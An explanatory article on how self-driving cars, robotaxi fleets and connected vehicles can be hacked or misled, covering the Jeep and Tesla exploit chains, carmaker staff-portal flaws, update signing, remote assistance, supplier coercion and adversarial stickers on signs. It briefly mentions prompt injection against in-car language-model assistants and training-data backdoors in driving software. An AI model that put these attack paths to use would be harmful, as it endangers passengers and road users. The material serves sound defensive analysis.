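# Hacking of Self-Driving Cars and Other Autonomous Systems, and Trust in the Companies That Run Them

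## What does it mean to hack an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that takes in its surroundings, selects an action and carries it out without a person approving each step. Self-driving cars are the best-known example, and others include robots and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that do tasks by operating other software. All of them are computers, nearly always on a network, and people can hack them. Hacking a system means making it do something its owner or user has not authorised, either by breaking into it or by feeding it deceptive input. Deceptive input matters more for a car than for an office computer, because a car has to act on whatever its sensors pick up.

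### One robotaxi trip

A passenger orders a car through an app. The order goes to the backend, the company's servers that dispatch, monitor, update and send commands to its vehicles, and the backend assigns a car and a pick-up point. An outsider can already interfere at this stage by using a stolen account, exploiting a flaw in the servers, or ordering cars in bad faith. In one reported case, fifty people simultaneously ordered robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, to one dead-end street, without breaking into any system (Hong, 2026, *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same*). The cars jammed the street, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning.

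A self-driving car measures its surroundings with cameras, radar, lidar (which gauges distance with laser pulses) and a satellite receiver. Perception software turns the signals into objects such as a cyclist or a red light, and planning software works out a path and a speed. Eslami and Yu (2025) point out in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* that an attacker can distort perception without breaching any internal system, because the sensors depend on physical signals from outside. The attacker can alter a road sign or spoof a sensor, which means sending false signals to a camera, lidar, radar or satellite receiver so that the system perceives something that is not there.

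The car carries out its plan through electronic control units, small computers that each run a function such as braking or steering. They receive commands over the in-vehicle network. The classic network is the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), a shared line on which every unit receives every message. In its original design, a CAN message carries no proof of who sent it, so an intruder who controls one unit can imitate another. A gateway, a computer that joins the car's separate networks, can filter what passes between, for example, the entertainment screen and the brakes. An attacker who can send forged messages to the control units can change braking, steering or propulsion directly, without having to feed the car false information about its surroundings.

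*Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (Sghaier, Hammi and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from many single-purpose control units to a few "zonal" ones under a central computer. The newer layout is easier to protect centrally and to update efficiently, but an intruder who gets into the central computer can reach more of the vehicle's systems.

When a driverless car's software cannot decide how to get past an unusual road closure, the car can send a request to remote assistance, staff who advise it from a distance, usually without steering it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 such staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, and stresses that the on-board system can use or reject their advice. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven US companies by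 the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. On paper, then, a stolen staff login would give a hacker more control over a car at Tesla than at Waymo.

One of the seven was Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, argued that because the design allows no remote control of steering, brakes or accelerator, neither Aurora's staff nor outsiders can drive a truck from afar. That seems right for the assistance link, but the argument doesn't cover an attacker who changes the truck's own software. The on-board check also doesn't always catch bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. As far as anyone has reported, that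 error was unintentional, but someone could deliberately send false information by the same route.

After the trip, the car may receive an over-the-air update, which is new software that the company sends by radio, often to a whole fleet at once. Anyone who can tamper with the update can rewrite the car's software. If the car has an assistant built on a language model, an attacker can also try prompt injection, which means placing text where the model will read it and take it for an instruction.

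All these points make up the attack surface, meaning every place where an attacker can reach a system or influence what it does. A vulnerability is a flaw in design, code or procedure that an attacker can use. The UN's cybersecurity regulation for vehicles, available on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, defines risk separately as the potential that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and thereby cause harm. A flaw that nobody can reach is still a vulnerability, but it poses little risk.

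Cars contain a great deal of code, and flaws can go unnoticed in it. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU governments with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reports that the code in each vehicle doubled from 100 million lines in 2015 to 200 million in 2020. Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, the security researchers who remotely took over a Jeep in 2015, argue in Dark Reading's *Miller & Valasek* that code will always have vulnerabilities, so engineers should remove whatever the car does not need, including Bluetooth.

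### What changes when nobody is at the wheel

Plenty of cars can steer themselves for a while without being robotaxis. The usual yardstick is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard with six levels:

- Level 0: a person does all the driving.
- Levels 1 and 2: driver assistance. The car handles steering, speed or both, while the driver supervises and does the rest.
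- Level 3: the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4: the system does the whole task within set conditions, such as one part of a city, and needs nobody on standby.
- Level 5: the same, without the limits on where and when.

From Level 3 upwards, the proper term is "automated driving system", meaning the hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, within set conditions. SAE International lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, but both are still widely used. A robotaxi with an empty driver's seat is Level 4. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum has adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems and amended about 90 older regulations to also cover vehicles without traditional driver controls.

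For hacking, the levels matter mainly because they determine who is responsible for bringing the car to a safe stop when something fails. A safe stop, which regulators call a minimal risk condition, is the state a driverless vehicle enters when it cannot continue, usually a halt. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver is responsible. At Level 3, the person on standby is responsible, although some systems can reach a safe stop themselves in some circumstances. At Levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to do so by itself, whether it halts in its lane, leaves the traffic first or returns to the depot. SAE International also describes a last resort for failures that disable the automated driving system altogether, in which a separate function of the vehicle brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

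These arrangements handle a broken part better than they handle an intruder. A driver who feels the car swerve can brake. In a driverless car, the software that should detect the trouble and stop the car may be the software that the intruder has altered. As Miller said in Dark Reading, an occupant without a steering wheel and brakes relies completely on the car to drive itself, "so the stakes are even higher." Remote staff cannot make up for the missing driver. In a letter that the senator's office published together with Interiano's, Waymo wrote that it does not design assistance requests for real-time collision avoidance, and that an answer takes a matter of seconds.

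A human driver adds a second, independent judgement but is not a complete safeguard. A person supervising a Level 2 car may be looking at a phone, and a brake pedal that works through a computer is only as reliable as that computer. A driverless car needs another source of independent judgement, for instance a separate braking computer that the main one cannot reprogram.

### Safety is not security

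Security is protection from deliberate attacks, as opposed to safety, which deals with accidents. An attack on the brakes can cause the same kind of crash as an accidental brake failure, but security and safety call for different reasoning.

A safety engineer estimates how often a part fails and adds a second part, on the assumption that both will rarely fail together. That assumption mostly holds for random faults, but not for attacks. If both parts run the same flawed software, one attack defeats both, and the attacker can wait until the car is on the motorway. Past performance is also a poorer guide to security than to safety. Waymo told the senator that its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas, over its first 127 million driverless miles. That is good evidence about safety but almost none about security, because those miles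 presumably included few serious attacks, or none. A vehicle can also be secure without being safe. A shuttle with no radio link, kept in a locked depot, would be very hard to hack but might still hit a cyclist whom its software had misread.

Rules written for safety can therefore leave gaps in security. Type approval is the government certification that a vehicle model needs before sale in many markets. The NIS Cooperation Group found that the EU's type-approval rules address many of the top risks it had identified, but that the regime "was mainly created to ensure traffic safety" and does too little against, for example, a supplier under pressure from its own government. Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which supplies vehicle software, complained to Hong that policymakers keep safety and security apart although "they are tied at the hip." QNX stands to gain from more spending on security, but the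 observation fits what the EU governments found.

Safety and security sometimes conflict. A car that stops whenever it is unsure is safer in ordinary traffic, but it is also simple for an attacker to stop. Mcity's *Cybersecurity in self-driving cars* (2018), from a research centre at the University of Michigan, contains a hypothetical case of a defence that works but makes a passenger miss a doctor's appointment. The car detects a hack and will not leave the driveway because home is its pre-programmed safe destination.

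### What attackers want

The driveway case is an example of disruption, in which the attacker stops the service or makes it useless. In another of Mcity's scenarios, the attacker takes control and makes the car carry its passenger to a desolate road and pull over. Control, the aim most people picture first, is usually harder than disruption because the attacker has to make the vehicle do something particular, not just stop it from doing what it should. Thieves also want control, if only for long enough to drive off. Sghaier and colleagues mention a Toyota RAV4 that thieves stole in 2022 through its CAN bus.

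An attacker can steal data while the car runs normally, so the victim may never notice. A car with cameras on every side records its surroundings as well as its passengers' habits. The NIS Cooperation Group lists location, user preferences and data about restricted areas outside the vehicle, and treats surveillance and espionage as serious possibilities.

Extortion is a demand for money that uses one of the other three as a threat. In the Mcity version, a customer calls the car from a shop and gets a text message demanding $100 in Bitcoin before the car will come. In an attack on a fleet, the obvious target for extortion would be the operator, the company that runs the service day to day, because it loses fares while its cars stand still.

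A defence against one aim may not prevent another. For example, encryption stops a stranger from reading the messages between the car and its backend, but not from jamming the radio.

### One vehicle or the whole fleet

All cars of one model run much the same code, so a vulnerability in one is probably a vulnerability in all. Whether an attacker can exploit it in all of them at once depends on what the attacker can access. Someone who plugs a device into a parked car can compromise only that car, so attacking a thousand cars this way would take about a thousand visits. An altered road sign can mislead many cars, but only as each one passes it, so reaching a thousand could take a long time.

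An attack on a part that vehicles share can affect many of them at once, and Eslami and Yu name several such parts. A malicious update may reach an entire fleet, corrupted map data may misroute cars across a wide area, and a poisoned training dataset (the examples from which perception software learns) may impair perception in every vehicle that uses it. The backend is another shared part, since it sends commands to all the cars. A shared failure can also halt many vehicles at once without an attacker, as an outage did to robotaxis in Wuhan, China.

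The harm from a hack also depends on how many vehicles it affects. Several hundred robotaxis stopped at rush hour could block a city's ambulances, whereas a single stopped car is a nuisance. Attackers could use over-the-air updates to reach many cars at once, but a company that learns of a flaw can use the same system to fix every car without the garage visit that older vehicles needed. Removing these updates would close one route for attackers but leave other flaws open for longer.

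### Whom the passenger has to trust

The passenger sees one company's logo, but the ride depends on the vehicle maker, the developer of the driving software, the operator, and suppliers of everything from modems to cloud servers. The law firm Osborne Clarke addressed its advice to businesses on the EU assessment to nearly the same parties. Sometimes one company fills most of these roles. Tesla builds its cars and runs its robotaxi service with its own employees, whereas Nuro develops driving software and works with carmakers and mobility companies, so a fault at any of those firms can affect the ride.

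How dangerous each of these parties is depends on its access to shared systems. The NIS Cooperation Group worries most openly about a supplier that a government or military forces to plant hidden software. Such a supplier may already have legitimate access to the vehicle, which lets it bypass many of the controls that type approval requires. The software may go unnoticed for some time if the supplier sends it in a normal update.

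An autonomous system also includes the people who assist it remotely. About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, for vendor companies that Waymo supervises. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that operations abroad may fall under foreign law instead of US cybersecurity and data-protection requirements. Waymo responds that staff log in with hardware-backed authentication, that each account opens only the functions its holder is certified to use, and that only the US-based team handles the most complex events. These precautions are sensible if they work as the company describes. It is harder to find out how much a passenger depends on these assistants, because all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their remote staff step in.

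## How can an attacker get into the car or the company systems behind it?

The computers that control a car's brakes and steering rarely connect directly to anything outside the car. An attacker usually has to start with something less important, such as the entertainment screen or a website for the carmaker's staff, and work inwards. The other route is to misuse access that someone, such as a remote assistant or a parts supplier, already has for legitimate reasons. Researchers have documented many break-ins through screens and websites, and mostly reported the flaws to the companies before publishing them. They have much less evidence of misused legitimate access, so concern about it rests more on reasoning than on incidents.

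### From a wireless link to the brakes

In 2010, two American university groups showed that forged messages on a car's CAN bus could shut off the engine and interfere with the brakes. Critics replied that anyone close enough to plug into the bus could just as well cut a cable. A year later the same groups got in remotely by three routes, including Bluetooth, but they did not publish the car's model or the details. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) set out to settle the dispute by reaching the controls of an ordinary, unmodified car from far away and documenting how.

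The researchers picked the 2014 Jeep Cherokee after comparing the internal layout of many models. It had plenty of wireless connections, a simple internal network and driver aids such as automatic parking, and it fitted their budget. The driver aids matter because a car that can park itself needs a steering unit that accepts commands over the network, and an intruder can send the same commands.

The attack went in stages:

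1. Find a car. The Jeep's entertainment unit was online through Sprint's mobile network. Some of its services accepted connections from that network, as CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, later noted.
2. Take over the entertainment unit. One of the exposed services had a flaw that let the researchers run their own code. They could now change the radio and the air conditioning and read the car's position.
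3. Cross to the driving network. The entertainment unit sat on both of the Jeep's CAN buses, but the processor they had captured could not send messages there. A second chip did that job, so they replaced its software with an altered version.
4. Send forged messages to the control units, including those for the brakes and steering.

Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible* reports that the pair disabled the Jeep's transmission and later its brakes during a test drive for *Wired*, and that the car ended up in a ditch.

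Valasek and Miller gained only partial control of the Jeep. Their most powerful commands were diagnostic ones, meant for mechanics, and most control units ignore these once a car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 miles per hour. They could therefore disable the brakes and turn the steering wheel only at low speed. The Jeep also handled conflicting messages better than a Toyota Prius the two had attacked earlier. When the Prius received both genuine and forged braking messages, it acted on whichever came more often, whereas the Jeep's brake unit detected the conflict and switched collision prevention off. The research leaves open whether an attacker could steer a Jeep at motorway speed. Valasek and Miller put little effort into this part, and they point out that the speed limit on diagnostic commands would fail if an attacker could forge the speed reading.

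They had first reported a flaw to Fiat Chrysler in October 2014, and in May 2015 they told the company that the flaw could be reached over the mobile network. A patch came out on 16 July, *Wired* published its article on 21 July, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles on 24 July. Autoblog (2015) reported that owners had to install the new software themselves or go to a dealer. Many owners probably didn't do so right away, so Sprint protected cars sooner by blocking the relevant traffic on its network on the day of the recall. After that, an attacker had to get close to an unpatched car and use Wi-Fi or a small private base station.

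Eight years later, two researchers from the security company Synacktiv attacked a Tesla Model 3 at Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks. *Unlocking the Drive* (Berard and Dehors, 2023) describes the car as having a security gateway between the entertainment computer and the driving network, whereas the Jeep had one unit connected to both.

They got in over Bluetooth, through an error in how the car handled album covers sent from a phone. The program they took over ran in a sandbox, which kept it from using the network or starting other programs. They escaped through the chip that handles both Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, then attacked the core of the operating system. Even with full control of the entertainment computer, they still had to get past the gateway to reach the car's CAN buses. They judged the gateway's code to be carefully written and audited, but a mistake in how it installed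 updates let them replace its software and send whatever they liked on the buses.

The Tesla was a much harder target than the Jeep and required three separate exploits in a row. Two specialists still needed only about four months, from December 2022 to March 2023, and called it "not so long of a work". They had broken into a Tesla the year before, and Tesla gave them two test computers and the keys to log in to them, help that a criminal would lack. They got other units from eBay, where anyone could buy them.

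The result also has limits. SecurityWeek reported that the pair entered the contest with two separate attacks, one on the entertainment computer and one on the gateway, and that the gateway attack alone earned them $100,000 and the car. They stopped at the CAN buses and did not test how the brakes or steering would respond to forged messages, the stage where the difficulties began with the Jeep. Bluetooth also has a short range, so this attack would have to start near each car.

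Tesla repaired the flaws quickly. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 bcmdhd Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2023) records that the company learned of one of them on 30 March 2023 and fixed it in software version 2023.12. But *0-click RCE on Tesla Model 3 through TPMS Sensors* (Berard, Imbert and Dehors, 2024) lists successful contest entries by the same team through Wi-Fi in 2022, Bluetooth in 2023, and the mobile network and tyre-pressure sensors in 2024. Sandboxes and gateways make each break-in slower and more expensive, but they do not reduce the number of radios on a car, each of which gives an attacker another place to start.

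### Through a website for staff

A carmaker's website may be able to reach every connected car the company has sold. An attacker who gains an employee's access rights on such a site doesn't need a flaw in the car itself, because the car receives a genuine command from the company's own server.

Security researcher Sam Curry and several colleagues specialise in finding such weaknesses. According to a summary by the NIS Cooperation Group, in 2022 they found ways into the systems of a wide range of manufacturers through wrongly configured accounts, web portals and leaked passwords for cloud services. Two later cases show in more detail what an attacker can do with such access.

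In June 2024, the group found flaws at Kia that let them take over functions of a car in about 30 seconds using only its number plate. Paganini (2024), in *Hacking Kia cars made after 2013 using just their license plate*, places the flaws in Kia's dealer portal. The attacker could also become a second registered user of the car without the owner noticing. Curry, in *Hacking Kia*, points out that the attack worked whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service.

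In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes buying his mother a 2023 Impreza on condition that he could try to hack it. The customer app was properly secured, so he and Shubham Shah looked for employee websites and found an administration panel open to the internet. Its password-reset function did not check that the request came from the account's owner, and its second login step existed only in the visitor's browser, so the server never enforced it. Once inside, they could look up nearly any connected Subaru in the United States, Canada and Japan.

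| | Kia, found June 2024 | Subaru, found November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could control | Locks, starting and stopping, horn and lights | Locks, starting and stopping |
| What an attacker could only see | Location; owner's name, phone number, email and home address; camera images on some models | Location now and over the past year; home address, emergency contacts, partial billing details, support calls |
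| What an attacker had to know | The number plate | The number plate, a phone number, an email address, or a surname and postcode |
| Time until the fix | About two months | Less than a day |

Neither column includes steering, brakes or accelerator. The NIS Cooperation Group classes the 2022 findings as manipulation of vehicle control systems, but if Kia and Subaru are typical, this means the functions in an owner's phone app, not the driving. The loss of data may be more serious. Curry retrieved about 1,600 locations for his mother's car from one year, accurate to within five metres, which would be plenty for a stalker or a burglar. When he unlocked a friend's car with her permission, she received no notification.

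Kia confirmed that nobody had used the flaws in its systems maliciously, and Curry reports the same for Subaru. Kia took longer to fix its flaws, from June until mid-August, according to SoS-VO's *Millions of Kia Cars Were Vulnerable to Remote Hacking*. In Curry's list of Kia models, exposure grew with each model year. Many 2018 cars had no remote functions an attacker could use, whereas every 2023 model could be located, unlocked and started.

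The flaws were elementary, and the defence is well known. The server has to verify each login and permission itself, and the company can alert owners when someone adds a user or opens a door. Misuse of legitimate access is harder to prevent. Customer service staff need to look up customers, so thousands of accounts may have legitimate access to every car. Curry says that an 18-year-old employee in Texas can look up the billing details of a driver in California without setting off an alarm, and that "the whole thing relies on trust." A company can restrict each account to the cases assigned to it, though this slows service.

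A robotaxi company's backend decides where the cars go, so its commands are more consequential than those from Subaru's panel. The Kia and Subaru findings suggest that an attacker would try staff accounts first, but they are not evidence of how well robotaxi companies guard those accounts.

### Over-the-air updates

A car that accepts software updates by radio must be able to tell the company's software from anyone else's. It does this by checking a digital signature. The company signs each update with a private key that it keeps secret, and every car holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

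The Tesla gateway uses a signature scheme called Ed25519, and its arithmetic is short enough to follow. It works with points on a curve, which one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. Multiplying is easy, but working backwards from the result to the number is infeasible with any known method on today's computers. The company chooses a secret number *a* and publishes the point *A* = *aB*, where *B* is a fixed point that everyone knows. To sign an update *M*, it takes these steps:

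1. It generates another secret number *r*, different for each update, and computes the point *R* = *rB*.
2. It feeds *R*, *A* and *M* into a hash function, which condenses them into a single number *h*. Changing one character of the update gives a completely different *h*.
3. It computes *s* = *r* + *ha*, with the numbers wrapping round at a fixed limit. The signature is the pair (*R*, *s*).

The car calculates *h* itself and checks whether *sB* = *R* + *hA*. The two sides are equal for a genuine signature because *sB* = *rB* + *haB*. If someone has altered the update, *h* is different and the check fails. An attacker would need *a* to produce a new *s* that passes the check, and *a* never leaves the company.

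If an attacker takes over the server that distributes updates but does not have the private signing key, cars will reject any altered software the attacker sends. The attacker could still withhold a security fix, or perhaps send an old, validly signed version with a known flaw, unless the cars block earlier versions. With the private key, the attacker can sign anything, and each car that holds the matching public key will install it. The attacker may not need to steal the key. If the distribution server can request signatures automatically, whoever controls the server can have malicious software signed in the normal way.

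The check inside the car can fail as well. In the Jeep, the chip that connected the entertainment unit to the driving network accepted the researchers' altered software. The Tesla gateway checked signatures, but it checked each file on arrival and installed it later without checking again. Berard and Dehors found that they could swap in another file between the two steps. They didn't need Tesla's private key, but they first needed control of the entertainment computer in that particular car, so the flaw alone didn't let them attack the whole fleet. Tesla changed the gateway so that it deletes any file that fails the check and marks the ones that pass.

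The gateway also had a weakness that affects recovery. When a computer of this kind starts up, each piece of software verifies the next before running it. The gateway's hardware did not verify the first piece, so an intruder who replaced it could switch off the later checks. A chip that verifies the first piece in hardware fixes this weakness.

UN rules that the EU applies require a manufacturer to have a certified system for managing updates and to renew the certification at least every three years. The NIS Cooperation Group lists signing, version control and the ability to undo a bad update among the requirements. National experts who took part in its assessment objected that the manufacturer itself verifies what its updates contain. Signing does not resolve this objection, because a signature proves where software came from and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is harmless.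 If someone has hidden a backdoor (a concealed way in) in a free software library that carmakers use, the company will sign it in good faith.

Companies can make such an attack harder by keeping the private key on a device without an internet connection, requiring two people to approve each signature, and sending each update to a small number of cars first. This trial catches malicious code only if the code does something during the trial, and an attacker can set it to wait. The real incidents that the NIS Cooperation Group lists for carmakers' servers are mainly thefts and accidental leaks of data. A malicious update to a whole fleet remains hypothetical, though the way updates work makes it possible.

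### Remote assistance

On 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told the US Senate's commerce committee that some of the people who advise its cars work in the Philippines. SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, then spoke of "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Peña answered that the vehicle always remains in charge of the driving and that hackers "cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." He could not say how many of the advisers were abroad, but Waymo supplied the figure in a letter thirteen days later.

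The letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with those of other companies, also describes the staff's work. When a car sends a request, Waymo's system passes it to an assistant with the right certification. Assistants don't watch particular cars. They may check whether a cabin is clean or suggest a path round an obstacle. The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and usually resolves the matter before an answer arrives.

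One tool goes further by letting a specialist in the United States move a car that has stopped in a lane of a fast road. The car creeps onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles. Waymo had never used the tool outside training, and The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) confirms that staff in the Philippines have no access to it. The company doesn't regard this as remote driving, and a car moving that slowly would be of limited use as a weapon. But the tool still moves a car by remote command, so Peña's assurance depends on how well Waymo protects it.

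Tesla gives its remote assistants more control. Besides driving a car slowly as a last resort, they can nudge it forwards or backwards, lock and unlock the doors, restart its systems and change its destination. Tesla's safeguards are also more specific. Staff log in with a hardware device, connect only to cars that the software assigns to them, and can start driving only when the car is standing still. Tesla says it records every remote action. These safeguards would hinder an outsider with a stolen password. A bribed or blackmailed employee would get past most of them, having the hardware device and a reason to be logged in, but could not choose which car to attack.

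Politicians from both parties have raised the concern, including Buddy Carter, a Republican in the House of Representatives. Part of it is about safety, because Waymo's overseas staff need a local driving licence but not an American one, and signals take longer to reach them. The typical one-way delay is 250 milliseconds, against 150 within the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but an extra tenth of a second matters little when staff are answering a question, which takes seconds anyway. On security, the strongest argument is the senator's point about foreign law, since the technical exposure is much the same wherever the assistant works.

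The school bus incident supports that view. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a bus and prompted an assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, who was in Michigan according to accident investigators at the NTSB, wrongly answered "No". Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash.

The car's ability to reject advice is only a partial defence against someone who deliberately gives a wrong answer. It works well against a path that would lead into a cyclist the car can see, but less well when the car has asked for help because its own software could not settle a question, since it then has little to check the answer against. An attacker with a few stolen logins would affect few trips, because they would have to wait for requests and would get one car at a time. Someone who broke into the servers that distribute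 the requests could falsify or block many answers at once. Several companies told the senator that their cars are designed to come to a safe stop if they cannot reach an assistant in time, so cutting the link would strand the cars that needed help.

### Suppliers

A supplier may not need to break in. The NIS Cooperation Group's assessment, dated 30 January 2026, is the fullest public account of this risk. The EU released it two weeks later with the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026), which sets out a common approach to judging suppliers of information technology.

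The assessment rests on expert judgement. Specialists from the EU's member states first collected possible attacks on connected and automated vehicles, 107 in all. They then put each into a category for impact and a category for likelihood, and gave reasons. Workshops and further discussions led to the conclusions. Fourteen risks received "critical" for impact and "medium" for likelihood, and no risk received a higher combination. These are the top risks:

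| Part of the system | Top risks |
|---|---|
| Driving software | An attacker deceives it with manipulated input; a hostile state alters it during training; an attacker reaches it from another part of the vehicle |
| Vehicle controls | An attacker disrupts the moving vehicle through its radio connections; makes the battery overheat and burn; manipulates the electronic control units |
| Communications | An attacker uses them to reach other vehicle systems |
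| Sensors | An attacker gets from the sensors into other systems, or from other systems into the sensors |
| Charging | An attacker makes a charger overcharge the battery, which may explode |
| Company servers | An attacker hides a backdoor in a widely used open-source library; tampers with an over-the-air update |
| Suppliers | A hostile state forces a vehicle manufacturer, or one of its direct suppliers, to build in hidden means of manipulating the fleet |

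All fourteen risks have the same score, so the list does not rank them, and "medium" does not correspond to a number of attacks per year. The group has not published its full method, so outsiders cannot retrace why it put a risk in one category rather than the next. Some scores look odd. For example, the experts gave data collection by risky suppliers a lower impact score because it is already happening, which seems like a reason for concern. The list is best read as a record of the risks that informed officials think are plausible and could do great harm.

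Charging is the least expected way for an attacker to get in, and it has some of the firmest evidence. The group cites a study of 235 public fast-charging systems in four European countries, which found that only 12% used the standard encryption for internet connections.

Three of the fourteen risks involve a state. In two of them, the state coerces the vehicle manufacturer or a direct supplier, for example of control units, sensors or cloud services, as already described. In the third, the state interferes with the training of the driving software, so that vehicles behave normally until they meet a particular situation or receive a particular command, and then misread the road. An inspector would find this especially hard to detect, because the flaw would be in the software's learned behaviour and not in any line of code.

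Some manufacturers can already stop their vehicles remotely, and buyers may not know this. Several carmakers can immobilise a stolen car remotely as a service to its owner. In 2022, a tractor manufacturer disabled machines that Russians had taken from Ukraine. In 2025, the Norwegian bus operator Ruter tested its electric buses and found an undisclosed function that would let the manufacturer stop a bus or put it out of service. None of these cases involved coercion by a state, and a remote stop function may have an innocent purpose such as maintenance.

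Self-interest usually deters a manufacturer from sabotaging its customers, since it would face ruin in court and in the market. The NIS Cooperation Group argues that this restraint fails when a government or military gives the order. It also describes such an event as "not highly likely" and a "black swan", which is hard to reconcile with a likelihood of "medium". The scenario seems to belong on the list because the possible harm is large and type approval does so little to address it.

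The group recommends that member states buy from several suppliers and have the legal power to exclude risky ones from critical supply chains. Excluding a company removes its privileged access, which encryption cannot do. But governments must identify the right companies, which the group concedes is complex, and a supplier from a friendly country can still be careless or get hacked. Using several suppliers limits how many vehicles any one of them can affect, but it gives the buyer more companies to check.

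### Reach and access compared

| Route | What the attacker needs | Vehicles within reach | What the documented case gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-range radio | To be near the car, and several unknown flaws | One at a time | Free access to a Tesla's CAN buses |
| Mobile network | A flaw in a service that is open to the network | Any vulnerable car in the country | Transmission; brakes and steering at low speed (Jeep) |
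| Staff website | One employee's account | Nearly every connected car of the make | Locks, engine start and location (Kia, Subaru) |
| Over-the-air update | The signing key, or control of the systems that use it | Every car that accepts the key | Altered software in one Tesla, through a faulty check |
| Remote assistance | A staff login, or control of the servers | With one login, one car at a time, when it sends a request | A car passing a school bus, after an honest mistake |
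| Supplier | Access it already has | Every vehicle with its product | A hidden stop function in buses (Ruter) |

Most break-ins by researchers have either reached many cars or gained extensive control of one, but not both. The Tesla attack gained deep access to a single car, while the website attacks reached millions of cars but did not affect their driving. The Jeep attack is the exception, because a flaw in one exposed service gave access to part of the driving controls in hundreds of thousands of vehicles. Valasek and Miller also discussed a "vehicle worm", a program that would spread from car to car by itself. Mobile operators can centrally block access to this kind of exposed service, as Sprint did.

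Updates and suppliers are the two routes that offer deep control of a whole fleet by design, and both require access that few people have. But an attacker might gain that access through an easier route. They could start with an employee's password, as at Subaru, and then move from the staff website to the systems that build and sign the software. Whether this is possible depends on how strictly the company separates the website from those systems, which passengers cannot see.

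## Can a self-driving car be misled or a fleet jammed without a break-in?

Strangers can fake the road signs, obstacles and ride orders that a self-driving car has to react to, so an attacker does not always need a password or a flaw in the car's code. Researchers have made cars brake for projected pedestrians, hidden real obstacles from a lidar, and redirected a small robot with a printed sign. It is less clear whether these attacks would work on a robotaxi, because most of the tests used driver-assistance systems or research vehicles.

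### How a car turns signals into objects

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and times the echo. The light travels out and back, so the distance to the object is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means the object is 30 metres away. Many measurements in different directions form a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of dots.

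The other sensors supply what the lidar lacks. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, while radar measures speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which the software treats as one more input.

Perception software usually finds objects in this data with neural networks, which are programs that have learned from large numbers of examples. A typical network calculates a score for each possible label, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and reports an object if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold means fewer missed objects but more false alarms. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects. Other parts of the software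 use these objects to predict how people and vehicles will move.

False input can pass as real because sensors measure light or radio waves but not their source. If a pulse from a roadside laser arrives at the right moment, the lidar registers it as an echo. The neural networks that interpret sensor data can also be misled, because they rely on statistical patterns that may differ from the features people look at. A well-chosen change to a sign can make a network mislabel it, even though a person would still read it correctly. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

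### Stickers and projections

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made networks misread a real stop sign by putting a few black and white stickers on it. The stickers looked like graffiti, but the researchers had calculated them. They searched for the change δ to the sign that minimises

λ‖*M*δ‖ + *P*(δ) + average of *J*(*f*(*x* + *M*δ), *t*)

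Here *x* is a photo of the sign, *f* is the network and *t* is the wrong label the attacker wants, in this case a speed limit of 45. *J* measures how far the network's output is from that label. Averaging over many photos taken at different distances and angles makes the stickers work from more than one viewpoint. *M* confines the change to sticker-shaped areas. The first term keeps the change small, with λ setting the weight of that term, and *P* penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

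The researchers photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the network labelled it a speed limit every time. When they drove towards the sign while filming with a phone, the network labelled it a speed limit in 84.8% of the sampled frames. A second network misread the sign in 80% of the photos and 87.5% of the frames.

The test did not use a self-driving car, however. Eykholt and colleagues had built both networks and knew everything about them, and a person drove the car at no more than 20 miles per hour. They also cropped the sign out of each image by hand, which a car's software has to do by itself. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's success rate fell to 70% against one network and 60% against the other. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported a more realistic test, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently misled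 the perception system of one commercial car on the road.

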